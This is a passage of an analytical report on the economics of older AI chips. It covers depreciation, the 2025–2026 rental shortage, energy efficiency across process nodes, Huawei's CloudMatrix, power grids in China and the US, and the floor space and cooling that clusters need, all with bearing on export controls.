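Old chips sell for less than their launch price. When new chips are easy to get, the owner of an old one has to sell or rent it at a competitive price. If new chips offer 41% more speed per dollar each year, an old chip has to lose about 29% of its value a year to keep up. Cottier and colleagues estimate the actual loss at 28% a year. At that rate, the chips for a given computation cost about the same at any age, and the buyer of old chips pays extra only for electricity, networking and space. The price of an old chip would have to fall a little faster to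 offset those costs too.

Rents at the end of 2025 fit this pattern for the H100 but not for the A100. IFP's rent for a B200 server works out at $4.43 an hour per chip. The B200 is 2.25 times as fast as the H100 in FP8, so an H100 would be equally good value at $1.97. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an article by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, gives its rent on 17 December 2025 as $2.10. An A100 rented for $1.35, but to compete with a B200 it would have needed to rent for about $0.31 if the B200 trained in FP8, or $0.61 if it trained in a 16-bit format. A100 customers were probably paying for something other than cheap training, such as a chip large enough for a small job. For a large training run, using A100s still cost much more than using B200s, after five years of falling prices.

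Someone who already owns old chips has already spent the purchase price, so only the cost of running them matters. Epoch AI's data-centre model uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 14% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, the 14.4 A100s that match one B300 in FP8 use about $1.10 of electricity an hour, and the 36 V100s that match it use about $1.50, compared with IFP's figure of $5.16 an hour to rent the B300. Staff, repairs and networking add to the cost of the old chips, but an owner whose A100s would otherwise stand idle can still compute more cheaply than a customer who rents the newest hardware.

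If others would rent the chips, an owner who uses them also gives up that rent. At $1.35 an hour each, those 14.4 A100s would bring in about $19 an hour, more than enough to rent three B300s. An American company should therefore lease out its A100s and rent B300s for its own training. A Chinese company that cannot get B300s does not have that choice, so it may be rational for it to keep running chips that an American company would give up.

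Better software can also make a chip cheaper to use as it ages. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) compare successive versions of Nvidia's software for training a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s. Between January and December 2024, training in FP8 became 34% faster, and the cost per million tokens fell from 72 to 54 cents.

When a chip is new, its rated speed can overstate its practical advantage over older chips. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that the GB200, a Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72, cost about 1.6 times as much per chip to own and run as the H100. Its rated FP8 speed is about 2.5 times the H100's, so at rated speeds the same computation would cost about 1.6 times as much on the H100. But the GB200 racks were still unreliable, and no one had yet completed a large training run on them. For a developer who needed to train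 a large model that month, the H100's practical disadvantage was much smaller than the ratings implied.

### When new chips are scarce

The price of an old chip falls only if customers can get a newer one instead, and by 2026 they often could not. In November 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in its *Charts of the Week* that H100 and A100 rents had stopped falling after dropping in the spring and summer. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 companies in the rental market, reports that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall as newer Blackwell chips became common.

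Rents kept rising after that. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. According to a16z figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents rose between January and October by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. The shortage has also reached the second-hand market. Another iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reported that V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory were selling at a markup of about $200, almost ten years after the chip came out, because they can still run some medium-sized language models.

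Rising demand and limited supply both contributed. SemiAnalysis cites the rapid spread of AI agents and of image and video generation. It also cites a sharp rise in memory prices, which made new servers more expensive and led some companies to delay or cancel new clusters. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that chip production had replaced electricity as the main limit on new AI computing capacity. TSMC and the three main memory makers had invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024, and new factories take years to build. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

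The effect of price increases on the cost penalty depends on whether prices have risen more for old or new chips. The table uses hourly rents per chip from three sources. The penalties cover rent alone and compare FP8 training on each Hopper chip with the B300.

| Rents | H100 | H200 | B300 | H100 penalty | H200 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's medians, 2025 | – | $2.82 | $5.16 | – | 1.2 |
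| Nebius list prices, October 2026 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $9.50 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| EconoTimes, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $10.85 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The second row comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* and shows what one cloud company, Nebius, charges to rent chips without a long contract. The third comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind its figures.

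On the November figures, training on H100s costs about 40% less than on B300s. Adding network and energy costs by IFP's method raises the H100's penalty to 1.0, or to 1.3 with Nebius' prices. The H200's penalty is 1.6 on the November figures and 1.5 with Nebius' prices, hardly different from a year earlier. The November figures are uncertain. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100, and Nebius charges only 20% more for it, so a November rent 2.3 times the H100's may reflect a small number of deals. Measures of the H100's rent also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October rent at $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but $3.53 in advertisements.

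The shortage has changed the total cost of the reference run more than it has changed the penalty for using older chips. At IFP's rents, the run would cost about $0.40 billion on B300s and $0.49 billion on H200s. At the November rents, it would cost about $0.84 billion on B300s and $1.19 billion on H200s. A developer renting the newest chips now pays more for the run than one renting H200s would have paid a year earlier.

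Customers without an existing contract may also be unable to rent chips at these prices. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Providers of short-term rentals usually change their prices only occasionally, so in a shortage they run out of chips before prices have fully risen. AI companies were also renewing their H100 contracts, some at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, which kept those chips off the market.

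The H200 is an old design, but Nvidia has to make new ones for export to China rather than sell leftover stock, and this takes scarce manufacturing capacity. CNAS, which opposes such exports, argues that every H200 for China takes factory capacity from chips for American companies. In March 2026, when H200 sales to China had stalled, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin. The two chips use different process nodes, so wafer capacity doesn't transfer one for one between them, but both depend on the same few memory makers and the same type of packaging.

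### The dispute over depreciation

Investors have been arguing about how quickly AI chips lose their value, which affects company profits. The answer also matters for export controls. If American companies retire their chips after three years, large numbers of used chips could reach the market at low prices, but few will if companies keep them for six years or more.

The longer a company expects a chip to last, the less depreciation it reports each year. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, whose depreciation is $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that the large technology companies write their chips off over five or six years, and that longer estimated lives for servers and network equipment added $2.6 billion to Meta's 2025 earnings. Amazon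 instead shortened its estimate from six years to five, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*.

The investor Michael Burry claimed in November 2025 that these lives are too long for products that Nvidia replaces every two or three years. He estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Kshirsagar took a similar view in his Princeton article. He doubted there were enough buyers for old training chips, which Nvidia had argued move on to inference and then to other work. He noted that H100 rents had fallen 70% from their peak of more than $8 an hour, and concluded that the rent barely covered running costs.

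That conclusion was too strong even then. Patel and Nishball had put the full cost of an H100, excluding the rental company's profit, at $1.42 an hour, well below the $2.10 that Kshirsagar quoted. Electricity for an H100 costs only about 12 cents an hour at Epoch AI's prices. Rents have also risen since then, which further weakens his conclusion. In October 2026, a16z found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

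There is also direct evidence that companies keep old chips in use. An analysis by the research firm Alpine Macro, cited in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), found that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity and that software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. According to CNAS, Meta has decided to keep some of its older data centres longer because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. SemiAnalysis found H100 customers who had renewed their contracts until 2028, six years after the chip's release. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' depreciation estimates are unreasonable, though he criticises other parts of the accounting.

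Rajgopal objects that a chip can still work without earning enough to justify its price. High rents do not show that older chips will keep earning enough, because those rents come from a shortage that may end. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* points out that most of a chip's loss of value comes from better chips rather than wear. That kind of loss is very hard to predict and could be sudden. In one inference test, SemiAnalysis measured about 17 times as much throughput on a GB300 system as on H100s, both in FP8. If such systems became plentiful, few customers would pay $2.95 an hour for an H100.

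An owner may also retire a chip that still makes money. In November, a B300 rented for about 2.5 times as much per kilowatt as an H100. A company with spare power can keep both, but one that has run out of power would do better to replace its H100s with B300s, if it can get them.

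## Power as a bill and as a physical limit

The argument that older chips are too expensive to use at all rests mainly on the electricity they consume. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made it most forcefully in *AI Chips* (2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that the energy costs of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels", and that total costs and delays are at least ten times those of state-of-the-art chips. They considered it virtually impossible to stay at the frontier of AI without state-of-the-art chips.

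They argue that chips made on older process nodes use more energy for the same calculation because their transistors are larger. Data-centre chips run day and night for years, so the electricity for an old one can cost more than the chip itself. In a companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), Khan estimated that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology, over a typical life of three years. He separately estimated that AI chips have an advantage of 10 to 1,000 times over ordinary processors, a factor unrelated to chip age.

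The price of the silicon matters less. Khan and Mann estimated that a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, would charge $331 for the silicon in a large reference chip at 16/12 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. A newer node fits more chips onto each wafer, but the wafer costs more, and the two effects nearly cancel out between 7 nm and 5 nm.

Jones (2020), whose company sells cost models to the chip industry, argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that the wafer prices behind these estimates were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though by less than an order of magnitude. Khan and Mann had assumed that TSMC earns the same margin on every node, but it earns more on old nodes whose equipment it has already written off. Correcting this would make old chips look slightly worse, so it does not weaken their conclusion.

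A bigger problem is that Khan counted the cost of producing a chip, which is far below the price Nvidia's customers pay. At Epoch AI's electricity price, an H100 and its share of the server use about $3,200 of electricity in three years. That is more than ten times what the silicon in Khan and Mann's reference chip would cost, but only a tenth of the $33,000 that Malagon and colleagues give as the price of an H100. Energy therefore matters much less to a company that buys from Nvidia than in Khan's comparison. Production cost is a better measure for a country that makes its own chips, as China is trying to do, because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit.

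### Ten times or one and a half times

Khan later co-wrote the IFP report that puts the extra cost of using H200s instead of B300s at about 50%. That estimate is compatible with the tenfold figure in his 2020 brief because the two compare different chips. The brief defined "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm or smaller, which then covered the four most advanced generations of manufacturing technology. The V100 (12 nm) and P100 (16 nm) both qualified, and the tenfold figure describes chips made on older nodes than theirs.

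The H200 and B300 also share a process node, so Khan's argument from transistor size gives no reason to expect a penalty for using the H200. The H200's penalty comes mostly from the extra servers and network equipment.

The 16 nm boundary is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, although both would count as state-of-the-art by the 2020 definition. Khan noted that his definition covered technology up to five years old. A five-year limit would now exclude the A100, since 7 nm chips entered mass production in 2018. IFP's method gives the A100 a penalty of 6.1 and the V100 one of 3.4 to 10, depending on the cost of networking. A tenfold penalty is thus plausible for a chip released nine years ago, but energy is not the cause, since electricity accounts for only 8% of the V100 cluster's cost at the top of that range.

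The result depends heavily on the older chip's age. In a blog post about a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, Buteau cites an estimate that chips on the newest node are about 33 times as cost-effective as those on "trailing" nodes. He warns that the figure depends on the choice of chip, the electricity price and how much of the time the chip is in use.

### Where the energy savings come from

Computing used to become more energy-efficient almost automatically. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* explains that for decades, smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so manufacturers could pack more of them onto a chip without overheating it. This effect, called Dennard scaling, has faded, and better manufacturing now explains only part of the improvement from one AI chip to the next.

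A server's maximum power divided by its peak speed gives the energy it uses per operation. One kilowatt per petaFLOP/s equals one picojoule, or a trillionth of a joule, per FLOP. The table uses dense speeds and the server figures from IFP's comparison.

| Server | Process node | 16-bit formats (pJ per FLOP) | FP8 (pJ per FLOP) | FP4 (pJ per FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 3.5 | – | – |
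| A100 | 7 nm | 2.6 | – | – |
| H200 | 4 nm | 1.3 | 0.64 | – |
| B300 | 4 nm | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The B300 in FP4 uses one twenty-fifth of the V100's energy per operation. Most of that gain comes from the number format, since the B300 is six times as efficient in FP4 as in a 16-bit format. The remaining factor of 4.2 comes from the process node and the design of the chip and server. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit at 5 nm draws 43% as much power as the same circuit at 12 nm. If that also holds for Nvidia's 4 nm chips, the node contributes a factor of 2.3 and the design a factor of 1.8.

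Export controls affect each source of efficiency differently. Controls on chipmaking machines can keep a country on an old node, but they do not stop its engineers from improving their designs or adding circuits for smaller number formats. A smaller format is only useful if developers can train or run their models in it.

Comparisons between generations often mix these effects. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, uses Nvidia's data to show that a server needed 1.30 kW per petaFLOP/s with A100s, 0.32 with H100s and 0.20 with B200s. That is a fourfold gain from the A100 to the H100, but the figures appear to use FP16 for the A100 and FP8 for the newer chips, all at speeds that assume sparsity. With 16-bit formats on both chips, the gain is only twofold.

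Recent gains in speed per watt are also smaller than the long-run trend suggests. If speed per watt had doubled every 1.6 years, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply, it would have risen 32-fold between the V100 and the B300. It rose about fourfold, measured at server level and in 16-bit formats. One reason is that the V100 already had specialised circuits for AI arithmetic, which the earlier chips in that trend lacked.

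A chip uses energy to move numbers as well as to calculate with them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading a single bit from external memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as calculating with it. This energy use matters most in the decode stage of inference, which reuses each number far less than training does.

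A newer node does little to reduce the energy needed to move data. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design for language models, compares published measurements at 45 nm and 7 nm. Arithmetic became 2.1 to 4.3 times as efficient, but reading a small block of on-chip memory became only 1.3 to 2.4 times as efficient, and sending a signal along a wire less than 2 times. Reaching external memory over a conventional connection took as much energy at 7 nm as at 45 nm. A buyer limited to an old node therefore loses less energy efficiency on work that mostly moves data than on work that mostly does arithmetic.

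### Could a better design make up for an older node?

*Defying Moore* examines how much AI performance depends on the process node, and whether a specialised 12 nm chip could match Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips (it counts the H100 as 5 nm). It uses 12 nm partly because US controls are meant to keep China from making or buying chips at 7 nm and below.

Its model divides the running time of an AI program into three shares. Memory bandwidth limits the share *b*, arithmetic speed limits *c*, and delays in small operations that the chip cannot easily run in parallel account for *l*. The gain from moving the same design to a newer node is then:

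speedup = 1 ÷ (b ÷ gain in bandwidth + c ÷ gain in arithmetic + l ÷ gain in small operations)

A 3 nm chip fits 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry into the same area as a 12 nm chip, and its circuits switch 2.17 times as fast, which makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast. The model assumes no gain in memory bandwidth, since a designer can attach the same memory at either node. Small operations become about 2.6 times as fast if their speed rises with the square root of the available area. For a language model, the article sets *b*, *c* and *l* at 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10:

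1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

According to the article, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm chips gives a language model at most a 2.9-fold gain, compared with the eightfold gain that people traditionally expect from three generations of manufacturing. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the gain is only 1.45-fold. Faster arithmetic helps so little because the chip still spends as long waiting for memory.

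That maximum depends on the chosen shares. In the article's test of BERT, an early language model, on a V100, arithmetic limited 72% of the running time. With that share, the article's performance model gives a speedup of 3.2. If arithmetic limited 90% of the time and memory bandwidth the rest, the speedup would be 6.2. Large training runs depend mostly on arithmetic, so an old node could be a bigger handicap for them than the article suggests. However, the performance model tended to overestimate speedups when it was checked against real chips. For BERT, it predicted that an A100 would be 2.3 times as fast as a V100, but the measured figure was 2.1.

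These results compare the speed of chips of equal size. By the article's own scaling estimates, energy efficiency improves by a factor of 2.3 from 12 nm to 5 nm and does not improve further at 3 nm.

To find out what design alone could achieve, the researchers modelled a chip called Galileo at 12 nm. It leaves out circuits that AI does not need and keeps data close to the arithmetic units, so that it reads external memory less often. They compared two versions of it with Nvidia's chips on a standard set of AI tests:

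| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Peak FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Maximum power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Average training speed against the Nvidia chip | 2.2× | – | 1.1× | – |
| Energy efficiency in training against the Nvidia chip | 6× | – | 3× | – |

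The G7 has about the same peak speed as the A100, so its advantage comes from being idle less. The G5 barely beats the H100 on average, because the largest die a factory can make at 12 nm does not hold enough arithmetic circuits to match the H100's peak speed.

Nobody has built either version of Galileo, so its results come from a simulation, whereas Nvidia's come from real hardware. New chips rarely perform as well as their designers' models. The tests ran fairly small programs, such as image recognition, speech recognition and BERT, on one machine at a time. In BERT training, the test closest to modern language models, the H100 beat the G5. The researchers attribute this to the H100's use of FP8, which they say a 12 nm chip could also adopt. A developer training a large model would need many more Galileo chips to hold it in memory, and would have to write software for an unfamiliar design.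 The researchers call software a significant hurdle.

Before the export controls, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Moonwalk* that specialised chips would often use old silicon because designing a chip for a new node costs so much more. A company that needs only a modest number of chips may save more on design than it spends on extra electricity. A Chinese chipmaker faces the same choice with fewer options, and the node gap it has to overcome through design is probably smaller than the gap between Nvidia's oldest and newest chips.

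### What the electricity costs

The electricity bill for the reference run shows that the price of electricity matters little to most buyers. The table assumes a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and servers running at full power for 90 days, and it excludes electricity for cooling. The last column shows how long the run would take at a site that can supply only 100 MW to its servers.

| Chip | Electricity (million kWh) | Cost | Share of 90-day rent | Time on a 100 MW site |
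|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 145 | $12 million | 3% | 60 days |
| H200 | 220 | $18 million | 4% | 92 days |
| A100 | 903 | $72 million | 5% | 376 days |
| V100 | 1,216 | $97 million | 7% | 507 days |

Using V100s adds about $85 million in electricity costs, but more than $900 million in rent. For someone who already owns the V100s, electricity would have to cost about 33 cents per kWh, or 29 cents if cooling is included, before the power bill alone matched the cost of renting B300s at the end of 2025.

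xAI's Colossus shows a similar ratio in a real cluster. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), its hardware cost about $7 billion and it needs 300 MW. A year of electricity at 8 cents per kWh would cost about $210 million, or 3% of the hardware's price.

A shortage of power can still stop a project whose developer can easily afford the electricity. A developer with a 100 MW connection could finish the reference run in two months on B300s. On V100s, the run would take almost a year and a half, by which time competitors would probably have released better models. Paying more for electricity would not get the developer a larger grid connection in time. Energy-efficient chips are valuable in this situation because they do more computing with the available power.

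Older chips make this problem worse, and clusters are already growing faster than their efficiency is improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that each year, performance per watt rose by 34% while the power needs of the leading systems doubled. Epoch AI puts the total power capacity of AI data centres in late 2025 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

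Huawei has built a large system around the assumption that power is easier to get than good chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips directly to one another across 16 racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips.

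The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Total power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Energy per operation (pJ per FLOP) | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Power per unit of memory bandwidth (W per TB/s) | 252 | 455 | 1.8 |

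Patel and colleagues give slightly higher ratios, with 4.1 times the power and 2.5 times the energy per operation. Both sets of ratios compare the systems in a 16-bit format. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* points out that the Nvidia system runs faster in narrower formats. If a developer could train in FP8 on the GB200s but needed 16-bit numbers on the Ascends, the energy ratio would double to about 4.6.

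The older node explains only part of the gap. The estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that a 7 nm circuit uses about 1.4 times as much energy as a 5 nm one. The remaining factor of about 1.6 must come from chip and network design. Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables, while CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues consider this a sensible choice for a company with plenty of electricity, since optical links let Huawei join far more chips than fit in one rack. Even including its network, CloudMatrix uses about 28% less energy per operation than an A100 server, which also has 7 nm chips.

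At 40% utilisation, the reference run in a 16-bit format would need about 536 CloudMatrix systems, which contain 206,000 Ascend chips and would draw 300 MW. GB200s would need 130 MW in the same format, or 65 MW in FP8. The electricity would cost $52 million on the Huawei systems, compared with $22 million on Nvidia's in the 16-bit format or $11 million in FP8. These sums are modest for a run of this size.

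A government could therefore remove the disadvantage in electricity costs quite cheaply. A subsidy of about $29 million would cut the price of power for CloudMatrix from 8 cents per kWh to 3.5, so that electricity for the 16-bit run would cost the same as on GB200s. The subsidy would not offset the extra hardware or Huawei's less mature software, and it would help only if the grid could deliver the extra 170 MW.

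### Grid capacity in China and the United States

China is better placed than the United States to supply that power. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has in total. About two-thirds of the growth should come from renewable sources, which supply less energy per gigawatt than a power station that runs all the time.

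Data centres take up a smaller share of China's electricity. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, gives these figures for the two countries:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data-centre use | 170 billion kWh (2025) | 192 billion kWh (2024) |
| Share of national electricity | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Projected use in 2030 | 800 billion kWh | 649 billion kWh |
| Projected share in 2030 | 6% | 11.8% |

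Li's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that presents electricity as a decisive Chinese advantage, but the US figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Going by the figures for China, even the reference run on V100s would use only about 0.01% of the country's yearly electricity generation.

China still has to move the power to where developers need it. Much of its cheap wind and solar energy is in the north and west, far from the biggest cities. Li reports that by July 2026 the country had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW. Companies are also building next to the power plants. In late August, Hohhot and Ulanqab, two cities in Inner Mongolia, signed 13 computing projects worth $20.3 billion with firms including ByteDance's cloud business and the chipmaker Cambricon. Training runs suit these remote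 sites because no user is waiting for an answer.

American data-centre developers often wait years for a grid connection. According to Yew and Wen, the International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by Li, expects US grid operators to serve only about 28% of more than 1,000 GW of data-centre connection requests. Some of those requests may be speculative, so the unmet share of real demand will probably be smaller than this figure implies. Companies that cannot wait are building their own power supply. Amazon, for example, is developing a site in Texas with a 7.65 GW gas plant.

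OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens the American lead in AI. It wants the US government to speed up power projects, which would benefit OpenAI itself. For now, American companies are shorter of chips than of power, and CNAS expected in May 2026 that this would probably last at least another year. Power could become the main limit again once chip production catches up with demand, because transmission lines take longer to build than most data centres.

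Export controls leave China with less efficient chips, but such chips would hurt a US developer more than a Chinese one because power is scarcer in the US. If a site's power supply is limited, a chip that uses twice as much energy for the same work halves the computing the site can do. With plentiful power, the chip only raises the electricity bill, which is small compared with the cost of the hardware.

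Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that China was short of chips, not power, and their chip estimates support this. They calculated that Huawei had obtained enough dies from TSMC to make 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs. In CloudMatrix systems, those chips would draw about 1.5 GW, a thousandth of the generating capacity that China plans to add by 2030.

However, a country with enough power overall may not have enough at any one site. With cooling, the V100 cluster for the reference run would need about 640 MW, more than twice as much as Colossus. A Chinese developer would have to find a site with a power connection that large or spread the run over several sites, with links between them fast enough to train a single model.

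## Space, cooling, networks and time

A developer who finds enough power for a cluster of old chips still has to house them and make them work as one machine. The table estimates the floor space needed for the reference run. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* describes a liquid-cooled rack that holds eight B300 servers, or 64 chips. H200 servers can be packed just as tightly. xFusion's *FusionPoD 720整机柜液冷服务器* describes a Chinese cabinet that holds eight such servers and supplies 105 kW, more than the 82 kW that eight H200 servers need. For the two oldest chips, the table assumes air-cooled racks of about 25 kW, enough for four A100 servers or seven V100 servers. It allows 6.25 square metres per rack, including aisles, which is the figure for a large Huawei system described below.

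| Chip | Servers | Servers per rack | Power per rack (kW) | Racks | Floor area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 4,500 | 8 | 121 | 560 | 3,500 |
| H200 | 10,000 | 8 | 82 | 1,250 | 7,800 |
| A100 | 64,000 | 4 | 26 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| V100 | 161,000 | 7 | 25 | 23,000 | 144,000 |

The A100 cluster has 14 times as many chips as the B300 cluster but takes up 28 times the floor space, because each of its racks holds half as many chips. A developer who put eight A100 servers in each rack and cooled them with liquid could halve the area. The table leaves out transformers, generators and cooling plant, which often stand outside the hall.

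Even the V100 cluster is not too big to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that the plot for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is larger than 450 soccer fields. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Envision opened a campus in Inner Mongolia in August 2026. Envision says the campus covers 120,000 square metres and can support a million GPUs. That area is close to what the V100s would need, though the figures are the company's own and Global Times is a state newspaper.

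### What the building costs

Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre counts land among the running costs, which are about a tenth of the annual total. The model's yearly charges imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion up-front cost is for computing equipment and $14 billion is for the building with its power and cooling systems. The building and these systems cost about $1.8 billion a year, or a fifth of the annual total.

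At that rate, 90 days of building use costs about $30 million for the B300 cluster, $45 million for the H200s, $185 million for the A100s and $250 million for the V100s. These sums depend on the clusters' power, not their floor area. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate for a one-gigawatt site near Abilene, where electrical systems account for $3 billion of the $30 billion cost and cooling for $1.7 billion. Euro2day's *Berstein* cites the brokerage Bernstein, which attributes nearly a third of the capital cost to mechanical and electrical systems. Leaving racks half empty therefore adds little to the cost if the total power stays the same.

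Chinese developers also build more cheaply. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that construction costs about $10 million per megawatt in the United States and $6 million in China. At the Chinese rate, a building for the V100 cluster would cost about $3.4 billion, compared with $0.6 billion for the H200s. Estimates of American costs vary widely. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited by Exame, puts the average for modern sites in the United States and Canada at $17.6 million per megawatt, excluding chips.

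### Air and liquid cooling

In an air-cooled hall, fans blow cold air through the servers and air conditioning removes the heat from the room. Air absorbs little heat per litre, so a rack that gives off much more than a few tens of kilowatts needs liquid piped to its chips. An A100 or V100 server can go into an ordinary air-cooled hall if the racks are not packed too tightly. Nvidia's newest racks need liquid cooling. A GB300 rack with 72 chips draws up to 142 kW, according to OKDIARIO.

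Simpler cooling offsets little of the extra cost of building for older chips. Epoch AI uses an industry estimate that liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to construction costs. An owner of V100s could avoid that premium but would have to build for more than eight times the B300 cluster's power. Liquid cooling also uses less electricity. A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI's typical American site has a PUE of 1.14, and the Chinese company Sugon claims less than 1.04 for its largest system, which sits in boiling fluid. At a site with 100 MW of computing equipment, the difference is about 10 MW.

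A chip's age does not strictly determine how it must be cooled. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) lists the Atlas 850, an air-cooled server with eight new Huawei processors. As many as 1,024 of these processors can work as one system. A Chinese operator with an older data hall could use the server without installing pipes for liquid cooling.

### Two Chinese giants and a site seen from space

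Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD shows how much computing fits into a modest hall even with weaker chips. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, describes a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT processors in 160 cabinets on 1,000 square metres, due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its rated speed is 8,000 petaFLOP/s in FP8. Twenty of these systems would together reach the speed the reference run needs, with about 165,000 processors on 20,000 square metres. Huawei also plans to connect 64 SuperPoDs into one cluster of 524,288 processors in more than 10,000 cabinets, according to Capacity's *Huawei Connect 2025 showcases AI's future with All Intelligence vision* (2025). The A100 cluster has slightly fewer chips than that.

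Sugon claims an even higher density for the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, completed in July 2026. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) reports 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in a 2,000-square-metre hall, with 1,500 tonnes of hardware and more than 1,600 kilometres of cable. The boards sit in a fluid that boils at about 50°C, and the vapour carries the heat to an external water system. The claimed area is plausible. An earlier Sugon system, described in Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*, has 640 cards per cabinet, and at that density 100,000 cards would need only about 160 cabinets.

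Li, writing in the same state newspaper, contrasts this hall with American campuses of more than a million square metres. This compares one room with whole sites, some of which include power stations. Many new American data centres use liquid cooling too.

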